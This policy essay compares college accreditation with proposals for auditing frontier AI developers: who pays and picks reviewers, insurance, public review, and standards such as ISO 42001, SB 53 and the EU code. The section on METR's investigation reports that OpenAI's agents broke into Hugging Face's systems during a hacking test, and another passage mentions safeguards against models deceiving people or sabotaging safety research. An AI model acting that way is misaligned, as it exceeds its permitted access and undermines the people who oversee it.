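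American accreditors can impose escalating sanctions, from a warning through probation to an order to "show cause" why accreditation should continue. These sanctions can damage a college's reputation, but only the withdrawal of accreditation ends its access to student aid, and the college then loses all of its aid at once. In a GAO review of expert opinion, a few experts proposed an intermediate status that would let a college keep some of its aid while it improved.

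Students may not understand the existing sequence of penalties. Some accreditors impose probation before a show-cause order and others do the reverse, according to the Center for American Progress (2018), a left-leaning think tank. Intermediate penalties also give a failing college more time to enrol students. They work best when each has a deadline and everyone knows what comes next.

### Political control through recognition

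Accreditors' control over access to public money also gives power to whoever recognizes them. During the 2023 campaign, Donald Trump called accreditation a "secret weapon" for reclaiming universities from the "radical left". *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (Turner, 2026) connects that pledge with the new federal rule.

An April 2025 executive order, *Reforming Accreditation To Strengthen Higher Education* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Secretary of Education to hold accreditors accountable if they required unlawful discrimination "under the guise of" diversity policies. Penalties could include suspending or ending their recognition. The order singled out the accreditors of law schools, medical schools and hospital training programmes. It also called for more competition among accreditors, easier switching between them and standards that favour "intellectual diversity"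 among academics.

The law still forbids the department to write accreditors' standards, but the department can set conditions for recognition. It turned the order into regulations during 2026. It announced a negotiating committee in January, and the committee agreed on a draft in May (American Council on Education, *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation*, 2026). The department formally proposed the rule in August. It issued the final rule in October without substantive changes, according to Spitalniak. The rule adds more than 20 requirements for accreditors to use when they evaluate colleges (Henderson, *College Accreditation Rule Finalized*, 2026). Accreditors may start preparing in January 2027 but cannot impose new requirements on colleges until July. Congress or the courts could still stop the rule.

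Part of the rule addresses the weakness GAO found: accreditors will have to give more weight to graduation rates, graduates' earnings and licensing exam results. This part has some support in both parties. The dispute is mainly about intellectual diversity. The department says the rule does not "mandate any specific policies", while the free-expression group PEN America warns that it invites political interference. *The good, the bad, and the vague*, by the free-speech group FIRE, praises some of the rule's protections for campus speech and criticizes other parts of the rule.

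The critics have a strong argument because the rule is vague. An accreditor that could lose recognition has good reason to guess what officials want and to ask colleges for more than the text requires. A later administration with different politics could use the same power.

Florida led five other southern states in developing a new accreditor for public universities, the Commission for Public Higher Education, which Governor Ron DeSantis supports. In October 2025 the commission was recruiting reviewers for its first ten institutions and still had to seek federal recognition, according to its *Call for Nominations/Applications for Members and Chairs of CPHE Peer Review Teams* (2025). Public university systems in all six states plan to use it, so state governments will have helped create the body that judges their own universities.

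Competition could push a complacent accreditor to improve, and reviewers who know public universities may do a better job. But Bob Shireman, an education official under President Obama, fears that easy switching will lead to "whack a mole" oversight, in which a college under pressure from one accreditor moves to another.

### What could depend on an AI developer's accreditation

No benefit comparable to student aid depends on accreditation for AI developers. Lawmakers could create one, and buyers, insurers or investors could create others.

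Accreditation would be most powerful if developers needed it to release a model, though it would then in effect become part of a licensing system. Withdrawing permission for models already in use could disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on them, so a government would find it easier to block only new releases. The developer could still train a more capable model and use it internally.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorizes. In return, victims could not sue a participating developer under tort law, which covers compensation for harm, when a customer misused its model. This protection would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct.

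The value of protection from lawsuits depends on what a developer expects to lose in court. A 2% annual chance of a $5 billion judgment would make protection worth about $100 million a year. But a developer that expects to win such cases has little reason to join. A company also cannot pay out more than it is worth, so damages beyond that amount do not make the protection more valuable. And because protected developers would have less to fear from victims' lawsuits, the private body would have to make them at least as careful as the threat of those lawsuits would.

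Ball would let the government revoke a private body's authority, which would remove the protection from every developer that relied on that body. The department faced the same difficulty with ACICS's colleges, and a transition period would probably be necessary here too. To limit political interference, Ball would confine these bodies by law to preventing physical harm and property loss. That would help, but officials can exert influence through recognition even when the law restricts them, as they can with colleges despite the ban on federal standards.

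Government contracts are easier to adjust, because an agency can exclude a developer from sensitive work and keep buying its other services. They matter less to a company that sells mainly to businesses and consumers, and officials who want a particular model can make an exception for it. Contracts can also carry political conditions. In July 2025 another executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its definition of ideological neutrality.

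Insurance would allow the most finely graded penalties, since an insurer can raise a premium a little after a poor review, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. But a rich developer can go without insurance unless the law or its customers require it. Insurers would also struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and could exclude it from the policy.

Investors and lenders could make accreditation a condition of funding. Losing accreditation would then hurt a developer that needs constant new capital to buy computing power, but investors mainly care about their own losses and might ignore a danger that falls mostly on the public. If a loan became repayable as soon as accreditation lapsed, the accreditor might also bankrupt the company by withdrawing accreditation, which is the same problem accreditors face with colleges.

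### Would a government penalize a company it needs?

Accreditors withdrew approval from roughly 0.2% of colleges a year in the period GAO studied. At that rate, an accreditor of six AI developers would withdraw approval about once in 80 years. The true rate would depend on how the developers behaved, but each would be far more important than the small colleges that accreditors usually closed. Officials might fear that withdrawing approval would help China, deprive the armed forces of a tool they use, or set off a fall in the stock market.

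Governments have hesitated in similar cases. After criminal charges helped to destroy Arthur Andersen, only four very large accounting firms remained. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to helping clients with fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise to reform instead of taking the firm to trial.

Aviation offers a more useful example. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because the factory had left out four bolts. The Federal Aviation Administration limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month until October 2025, rather than take away Boeing's permission to build aircraft, which would have hurt airlines worldwide. Boeing lost sales, but airlines could keep flying the aircraft that had passed inspection.

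A temporary penalty might be easier to impose on an AI developer than on a university in one respect, because many customers could switch to a rival's model. It would be harder if only that developer's model could do some military or scientific task. Public anger after a visible disaster might overcome these worries, but the accreditor needs a penalty it can use before one happens.

An overseer of AI developers should therefore be able to withdraw the benefits of accreditation in parts. If reviewers found that a developer guarded its models poorly, for example, the overseer could pause its new releases but leave its existing services running. If the developer then missed a deadline for fixing the problem, it could lose its liability protection for later incidents. A government would be much more likely to take either step than to close the company.

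## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

An overseer that can withdraw a developer's benefits must also be willing to do so. It will be less willing if the developer pays its fees and can switch to another overseer. This is a common cause of capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to serve those it oversees.

AI developers are about to hire reviewers on roughly these terms. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that commits each company to work with an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire these auditors by the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), but have set no date for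 the auditors to finish their work. A committee of each company's board will read the reports, which makes the auditor somewhat more independent of the managers. But the company still picks its auditor and can presumably replace it.

### Two competing accreditors

Suppose a law requires developers to hold accreditation and the government recognizes two accreditors, Strict and Lenient. Each has three developers as clients and charges $10 million per review. Strict finds that one client guards its models poorly and asks for improvements that would cost $40 million. Lenient would have accepted the existing defences.

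The developer would pay $50 million if it stayed with Strict and $10 million if it switched. Both accreditations count equally in law, so switching saves it $40 million with no legal disadvantage. Strict then loses a third of its income, and its other two clients learn that leaving is easy. Strict can either relax its standard or keep it and shrink.

This can happen without anyone lying. Strict's managers may sincerely conclude that a cheaper fix is good enough, or promote the reviewers whom clients find easiest to work with. The developer may not even have to leave, because they can foresee that risk and ask for less.

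Competition can also favour the stricter accreditor, if customers know the difference and care about it. The developer should stay with Strict when:

extra business from the stricter mark > extra cost of meeting the stricter standard

If banks and hospitals trusted Strict enough to bring in another $60 million of business, the developer would pay for the improvements. But customers mostly worry about their own losses, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Government recognition can make this worse, because a customer who sees two officially approved marks has little reason to ask which is harder to earn.

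The conflict grows if the reviewer also sells advice. If Strict earned another $30 million a year from consulting for the developer, a harsh review would put $40 million at risk instead of $10 million, and its reviewers might have to judge a system that their own colleagues designed. Arthur Andersen earned more from advising Enron in 2000 than from auditing it. The Joint Commission has an affiliate that sells advice to hospitals, although it keeps the affiliate's work separate from its surveys. A ban on consulting would remove this added pressure, but a harsh review would still put $10 million at risk.

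### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when the reviewed party loses control over the reviewer. Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose the auditor, paid the fee and could dismiss the auditor after a year, according to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* Nobody checked the auditors' work. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* explains that honest auditors were unlikely to get hired, especially by the worst polluters.

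Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), report a two-year trial with 473 factories. A random draw left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory got.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies visited a random 20% of the audited sites to repeat the measurements.
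- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just low enough for the factory to pass.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programmes. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors. In response, the factories cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were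 at the greatest risk of closure by the regulator.

This is much stronger evidence than most studies of oversight offer, because the researchers chose at random which factories changed systems. But the trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool, as the blogger gulzar05 (2017) points out, while a permanent system has to collect it from factories or taxpayers. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment of auditors from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

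### What would work with six developers

A central funding pool would be easy to copy for frontier AI. Six developers could each pay $10 million a year into a fund, or pay in proportion to the computing power they use, and no developer could lower its bill by getting a more lenient review. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run such a fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. The non-profit would also define who qualifies as an independent assessor and which methods assessors may use.

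A second team could also rerun some of the first team's tests on the same version of a model, for instance to measure how often its safeguards block requests for help with a cyberattack. This works less well when the reviewer has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, because two honest teams may disagree. A bonus for accuracy has the same limitation, because the payer must know the right answer, as it would if it had planted a flaw in the model beforehand.

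Random assignment depends more on how many firms and auditors there are. With hundreds of factories, an auditor who upsets one will probably never audit it again. If three auditors shared six developers equally and were randomly reassigned each year, an auditor's chance of getting a particular developer again within five years would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. The developer could not influence the draw, but it could make the next visit unpleasant or hire the auditor's best staff.

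The large number of readings also helped to expose the dishonest auditors in Gujarat, because one reading just below the limit proves nothing but hundreds are hard to explain innocently. Six reviews of very different companies will not produce such a pattern, so an overseer of AI reviewers would have to examine individual reviews closely.

The pool of reviewers is also small and closely connected. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have come under attack for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Picking reviewers at random from people who share friends, funders and former employers does little to make them independent. An outside body that checked for conflicts of interest before picking each team might do better.

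### OpenAI's credits for METR

A reviewer who takes no fee can still depend on the company under review. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses more than usual about the terms of the investigation.

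METR accepted no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy. But it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth, or nearly $70,000 a day. The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all in the time available, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

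A donor could have replaced the credits, but the investigators would still have needed OpenAI's permission. OpenAI let them use its model ten times as fast on the third visit as on the first, and switched off filters that had blocked some of their work. It also controlled what evidence they saw. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a much fuller set.

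OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation could cover, and it agreed with METR on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate, which an accreditor would most want to know. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR secured the right to describe the terms and to say whether important information was missing. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions.

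METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from continuing to invite outside investigators. It acknowledged that this worry "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. METR had this worry even though it had no fee to lose, and the same worry would make Strict ask for less in the example above.

OpenAI deserves some credit because it had no legal duty to let anyone in and gave the team more data when asked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence from the airline. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act asks developers of the riskiest models to give external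 evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

### Competing private regulators

The main proposals for AI oversight deal with the payment conflict in different ways.

| Design | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What is meant to keep the reviewer strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed reviewers | The developer | The developer | Fear of losing the licence |
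| Clearinghouse | A federal body | Developers, through a common fund | No need to please the developer |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's own losses |
| Public review | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | Political and legal accountability |

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. As Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the government would set the required outcomes, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private regulators, licensed by the government, would work out the technical requirements and compete for developers' business. Every developer would have to hire one, and the government would check that the regulators achieved the outcomes.

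Hadfield wants private regulators to compete because nobody yet knows how to test AI systems well. Companies that could profit from better methods would invest in inventing them, whereas a government agency would struggle to hire enough experts. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to make their services attractive to developers, but expects licensing to limit this, because a regulator that failed the government's checks would lose its licence and with it all its customers. With several regulators, the government could remove one and developers could move to another.

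The Department of Education's long struggle to remove the college accreditor ACICS is a reason for doubt, since the colleges had other accreditors to move to. Hadfield also expects fewer private regulators than regulated companies, which would make the regulators easier to supervise. This may be true of AI as a whole, but three regulators for six frontier developers would not save the government much work, and a regulator with two clients could lose half its business if one left.

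Measuring outcomes is harder. A government can check whether a hiring tool discriminates because the tool makes thousands of decisions, but catastrophes are too rare to check this way. A regulator that found a cheaper way to make models safe and one that demanded less could both go years without a catastrophe, and developers would prefer either to a more expensive rival. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for common harms than for the rare disasters that worry people most about frontier AI.

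Dean Ball's proposal for private governance would also let several private bodies compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Developers would join voluntarily in return for protection from some lawsuits. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that policymakers should try different approaches, with safeguards against a "race to the bottom". Because the government could revoke a body's authority, a cautious developer would have a reason to avoid the laxest one.

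Because the scheme is voluntary, though, developers could choose a more lenient body over a strict one, or join none. They would not join a body whose requirements burdened them more than the legal protection was worth. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This risk is greatest when a lenient review brings legal protection.

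### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system closer to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would set minimum standards for AI auditors, accredit those that met them and assign them to developers. Developers would pay fees to the system instead of to an auditor they had picked. The fees would also help new audit firms get started, which could enlarge the small pool of reviewers.

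The plan's main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad review could decline to join, and one that disliked its first auditor could stop paying. The clearinghouse could safely assign a strict auditor to a reluctant developer only if the fees were compulsory or the benefits of joining were very large.

Political interference is another risk. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and that agencies could keep a useful role by overseeing private auditors. But the clearinghouse would answer to the same government. Officials who wanted to help or punish a developer could influence which auditor it got, and this would be hard to spot with only six developers. A published rule for assignments, such as a fixed rotation, would make favouritism easier to spot.

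### Insurers with money at stake

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law & AI essay first published by AI Frontiers, objects to any system in which developers select and pay their certifiers. It counts California's SB 813 among the bills that would create such a system and says that the bill failed, but the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their judgement of a developer's safety.

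Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing damage for which a court would award $2 billion. An insurer that covers this expects to pay out $20 million a year. If a safeguard would halve the risk, the insurer gains up to $10 million a year by making sure the developer installs it, and can share the gain with the developer through a lower premium. An accreditor that overlooked the missing safeguard might lose nothing. The developer still chooses and pays the insurer, but an insurer that wins customers by ignoring danger will eventually have to pay the resulting claims.

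An insurer may also fund safety work that individual developers neglect. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it. The homeowner has no financial reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does. An insurer that covered most frontier AI developers would likewise benefit from research that made all their models safer.

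The insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. If a catastrophe could cause $200 billion of damage and the policy covers $2 billion, a safeguard that cut the damage to $100 billion would save the insurer nothing. Insurance also covers only what courts would make the developer pay. Under current law, victims generally have to prove that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. Few precautions are well established in such a new field, so insurers might expect to pay little even for harm caused by a careless developer, unless lawmakers also changed liability rules.

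Insurers don't seem eager for the job. Several, including AIG and WR Berkley, have asked US regulators for permission to limit cover for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI or whether promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still mostly prices risk without reducing it.

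Some variants would rely less on private insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. The developer pays the buyers interest, and the rate should rise if they think the developer is careless. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. A government can cover larger losses than any insurer, but its officials do not lose their own money when they set the fee too low, so the programme lacks part of what makes private insurance attractive.

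### Review by public bodies

Government reviewers do not depend on developers for business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. A government can also give its reviewers a legal right to see the evidence, a right METR lacked.

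Public bodies can be captured in other ways. Hadfield lists campaign donations, officials who hope for jobs in industry and budgets that depend on politicians, and thinks private regulators would probably be no easier to capture. Recent American policy supports part of this argument. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to give the government early access to their models, with a voluntary review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Axios reported that the order left out CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models.

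Hiring is difficult as well. The US Tech Force, launched by the government in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, had hired only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One (2026). The European Union has instead appointed 60 outside experts to advise on the most capable models, as Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Using outside experts eases the shortage, but many of them will have worked with the industry or hope to.

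Independence doesn't guarantee results either. In another experiment in Gujarat, the same four economists arranged for government inspectors to visit a random group of factories more than twice as often as others. The inspectors cited more violations but were no more likely to find the worst polluters or impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly. Inspectors in the ordinary system already chose many of their visits, and apparently knew roughly where the serious problems were.

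A public body could avoid some of these difficulties by choosing private reviewers rather than doing all the work itself. It would need enough experts to judge a review and repeat parts of it, but not enough to examine every developer in full. For six frontier developers, the evidence from Gujarat supports a compulsory common fund, reviewers whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss, and regular checks on their work. METR's experience suggests that the law should also guarantee reviewers the data and computing power they need, because a developer that can withhold these still has power over a reviewer it does not pay.

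## What an AI developer could be judged on

A reviewer whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss still needs a standard to apply. Hospital surveyors have a manual, and laboratory assessors have ISO/IEC 17025. Several documents could serve as the standard for frontier AI developers, but most of them call for a procedure for managing risk and leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

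### ISO's standard for managing AI

Certifiers already use one candidate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers an organization's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for developing or using AI. It applies to organizations of any size, so a bank with a customer service chatbot can seek the same certificate as OpenAI.

*IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces the ISO/IEC standard in full, requires an organization to assess its AI risks, treat the ones it finds unacceptable and audit itself, and requires its top managers to review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping logs of what an AI system does. But the organization decides which of its activities the requirements cover. It also sets its own criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks",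 and it may leave out a control if it documents a reason.

Suppose one developer decides that its models must be safe from foreign intelligence agencies, and another decides that protection from ordinary criminals is enough. Both can conform to the standard if they assess the risk, get their managers to accept the remaining risk, and follow their own procedures. An auditor may question a weak justification, but the standard sets no minimum level of security for the auditor to enforce.

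In January 2025, Anthropic obtained a certificate from Schellman, a private certifier. Anthropic (2025) called it "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Schellman holds accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which had suspended Washington's forensic laboratory four years earlier.

Anthropic's announcement did not specify which products or activities the certificate covered. An Anthropic help page lists it among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work. But when AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its own certificate, it named the four services covered. Scope matters a great deal for a frontier AI developer, because a model could be stolen or cause harm inside the company before any product exists.

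Certificates last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. When Anthropic received its certificate, there was no international standard for the people who audit AI management systems, but ISO/IEC 42006 followed that July. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to the general rules for certifiers. It covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, audit length and the withdrawal of certificates. It should make auditors better at finding out whether a developer follows its procedures, but it doesn't change the criteria they use to assess the developer.

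### Safety frameworks under California law

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it.

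The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that the developer's framework must address. These include the dangerous abilities and safeguards that frameworks typically cover, as well as the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no threshold and requires no particular safeguard. For example, a developer could arguably satisfy the requirement on the use of outside assessors by explaining why it seldom uses them.

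The law does make the developer's promises enforceable. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court. The law also bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken one of these promises by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that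 the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

An auditor would have had to interpret that sentence before checking whether OpenAI had followed it, and the best authority on what it meant was the company under review. A law that punishes broken promises also gives developers a reason to promise less. They could commit to "appropriate testing" instead of a specific test by a specific date, because breaking the vaguer commitment is harder to prove.

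### Following the rules and having good ones

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own rules, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether those rules and the developer's practices are good enough. The two can give opposite results, because a developer that breaks one of its strict rules may still be safer than one that follows lax rules perfectly.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how the answer to the first question can change while the danger stays the same. In the original 2023 version, the company committed to pause training more capable models if the required safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that one careful developer stopping while others went ahead could make the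 world less safe. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review of some reports.

Suppose a developer under the old policy had trained a more capable model without the required safeguards. A compliance auditor would have reported a serious violation, but could have passed the same model with the same safeguards if the developer had rewritten the policy first. SB 53 lets developers change the frameworks it covers in this way, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can then see the change, but the attorney general cannot penalize the developer for choosing a weaker rule.

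Loosening a rule is sometimes justified. The Joint Commission removed hundreds of hospital requirements, mostly by merging them, and Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct. But a compliance auditor checks whether a developer follows its rules, not whether the rules are adequate, and so cannot tell a sensible revision from one that is merely convenient.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the federal government set minimum standards for every framework. The government could raise the standards in each review cycle, and could relax a technical requirement only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. Private bodies might eventually check compliance, but only the government would judge whether a framework is adequate, because that judgement feeds into future rules. The plan would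 stop developers from loosening their commitments whenever they liked. It would also require officials to measure a margin of safety, which nobody can yet do with much confidence.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone further towards adequacy. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

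Developers that sign the chapter must examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They define levels of risk in advance and may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must also send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model.

The developer still proposes the criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, but here public officials can examine its reasoning and disagree. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

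Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act, so the code is more than a private pledge. If the AI Office explained its decisions publicly, other developers and reviewers could learn from them, and the decisions could gradually form a standard that an accreditor could apply.

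### Four levels of assurance

Reviewers also have to decide how thoroughly to investigate. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. An auditor might, for example, be checking a developer's claim that it tested a new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and followed its own rules before releasing it.

At the first level, *limited assurance*, an auditor spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on this one model. The auditor tests several versions, with safety filters on and off, reads a few internal documents and interviews some key staff. This could reveal that the model writes working attack code. But the auditor takes most of the developer's statements on trust and would probably not notice if staff ignored the written procedure.

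*Moderate assurance* takes months and extends to the company's practices. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, reads the records of the release decision, and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor also checks that the model under review is the one customers are using. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not problems in systems outside the sample or a determined effort to hide something.

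For *high assurance*, the lead auditor stays for years, sees every model, follows major decisions as the developer makes them, and may examine anything. Records of computing power use would show whether the developer had secretly trained another large model and left it out of the tests. Someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. Even so, a very sophisticated developer might tamper with the monitoring equipment.

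*Very high assurance* accounts for the possibility of deliberate cheating. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying a US-China agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, the second $1 million or more per audit, and the third and fourth several million dollars a year. For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, $5 million would be 1% of annual revenue, so access and technology are likely to be bigger obstacles than money. As of January 2026, auditors had reached only the first level. Brundage and colleagues thought the second could be ready by mid-2026, and that the third and fourth might follow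 in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as an early goal for the leading developers.

METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI is hard to place in this scheme. It was shorter than a typical first-level audit, but it drew on internal transcripts that first-level auditors might never see. Real reviews will often examine some areas in depth and others only briefly, and a single number could obscure that difference.

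The levels also measure the auditor's confidence in its findings rather than the developer's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The scheme would help an accreditor plan a review, but the accreditor would still need criteria for which safeguards to accept.

### Grades from outside

Some organizations already judge whether AI developers' practices are adequate, even without an agreed standard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence from published documents, test results and a questionnaire, covering 35 indicators for eight companies. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

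Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba received a D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI that could surpass human abilities.

These graders can criticize a weak rule even if the company follows it perfectly, which a compliance auditor cannot do. But they work mainly from what companies choose to publish. They can read a security policy but can't check whether the company follows it, so a company that writes well about safety may do better than one that practises it but publishes little.

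Results also depend on what the grader measures. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies only on risk management. In July 2025 it scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 22% against 20%, while that month's AI Safety Index gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. That agreement is reassuring, though the graders relied on much of the same public evidence. If a developer's right to release a model depended on its grade, differences this large would give it good reason to contest the grader's method.

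### What a review team would examine

An accreditor could combine the graders' freedom to criticize with an auditor's access to the company. The table lists six subjects the accreditor would probably cover.

| Subject | Evidence the team could use | Does anyone know what "good" is? |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Access logs, network plans, trial break-ins by hired hackers | Partly. Experts can rank defences, but no agreed rule links a model's abilities to the defence it needs |
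| Risk evaluations | Test results, repeats of the tests, models with planted flaws | Partly. A dangerous result is informative, but a reassuring one may come from a weak test |
| Internal use of models | Activity logs, the models' permissions, records of computing power | Hardly. Few outsiders have seen how developers use unreleased models |
| Who can stop a release | Release checklists, minutes of meetings, past delays | Yes for the procedure, no for the level of risk that should stop a release |
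| Incident reporting | The developer's own incident log, compared with what it reported | Partly. Laws set deadlines, but what counts as an incident is disputable |
| Whether staff can object | Complaint records, contracts, private interviews with current and former staff | Partly. Good procedures are familiar, but a lack of complaints is hard to interpret |

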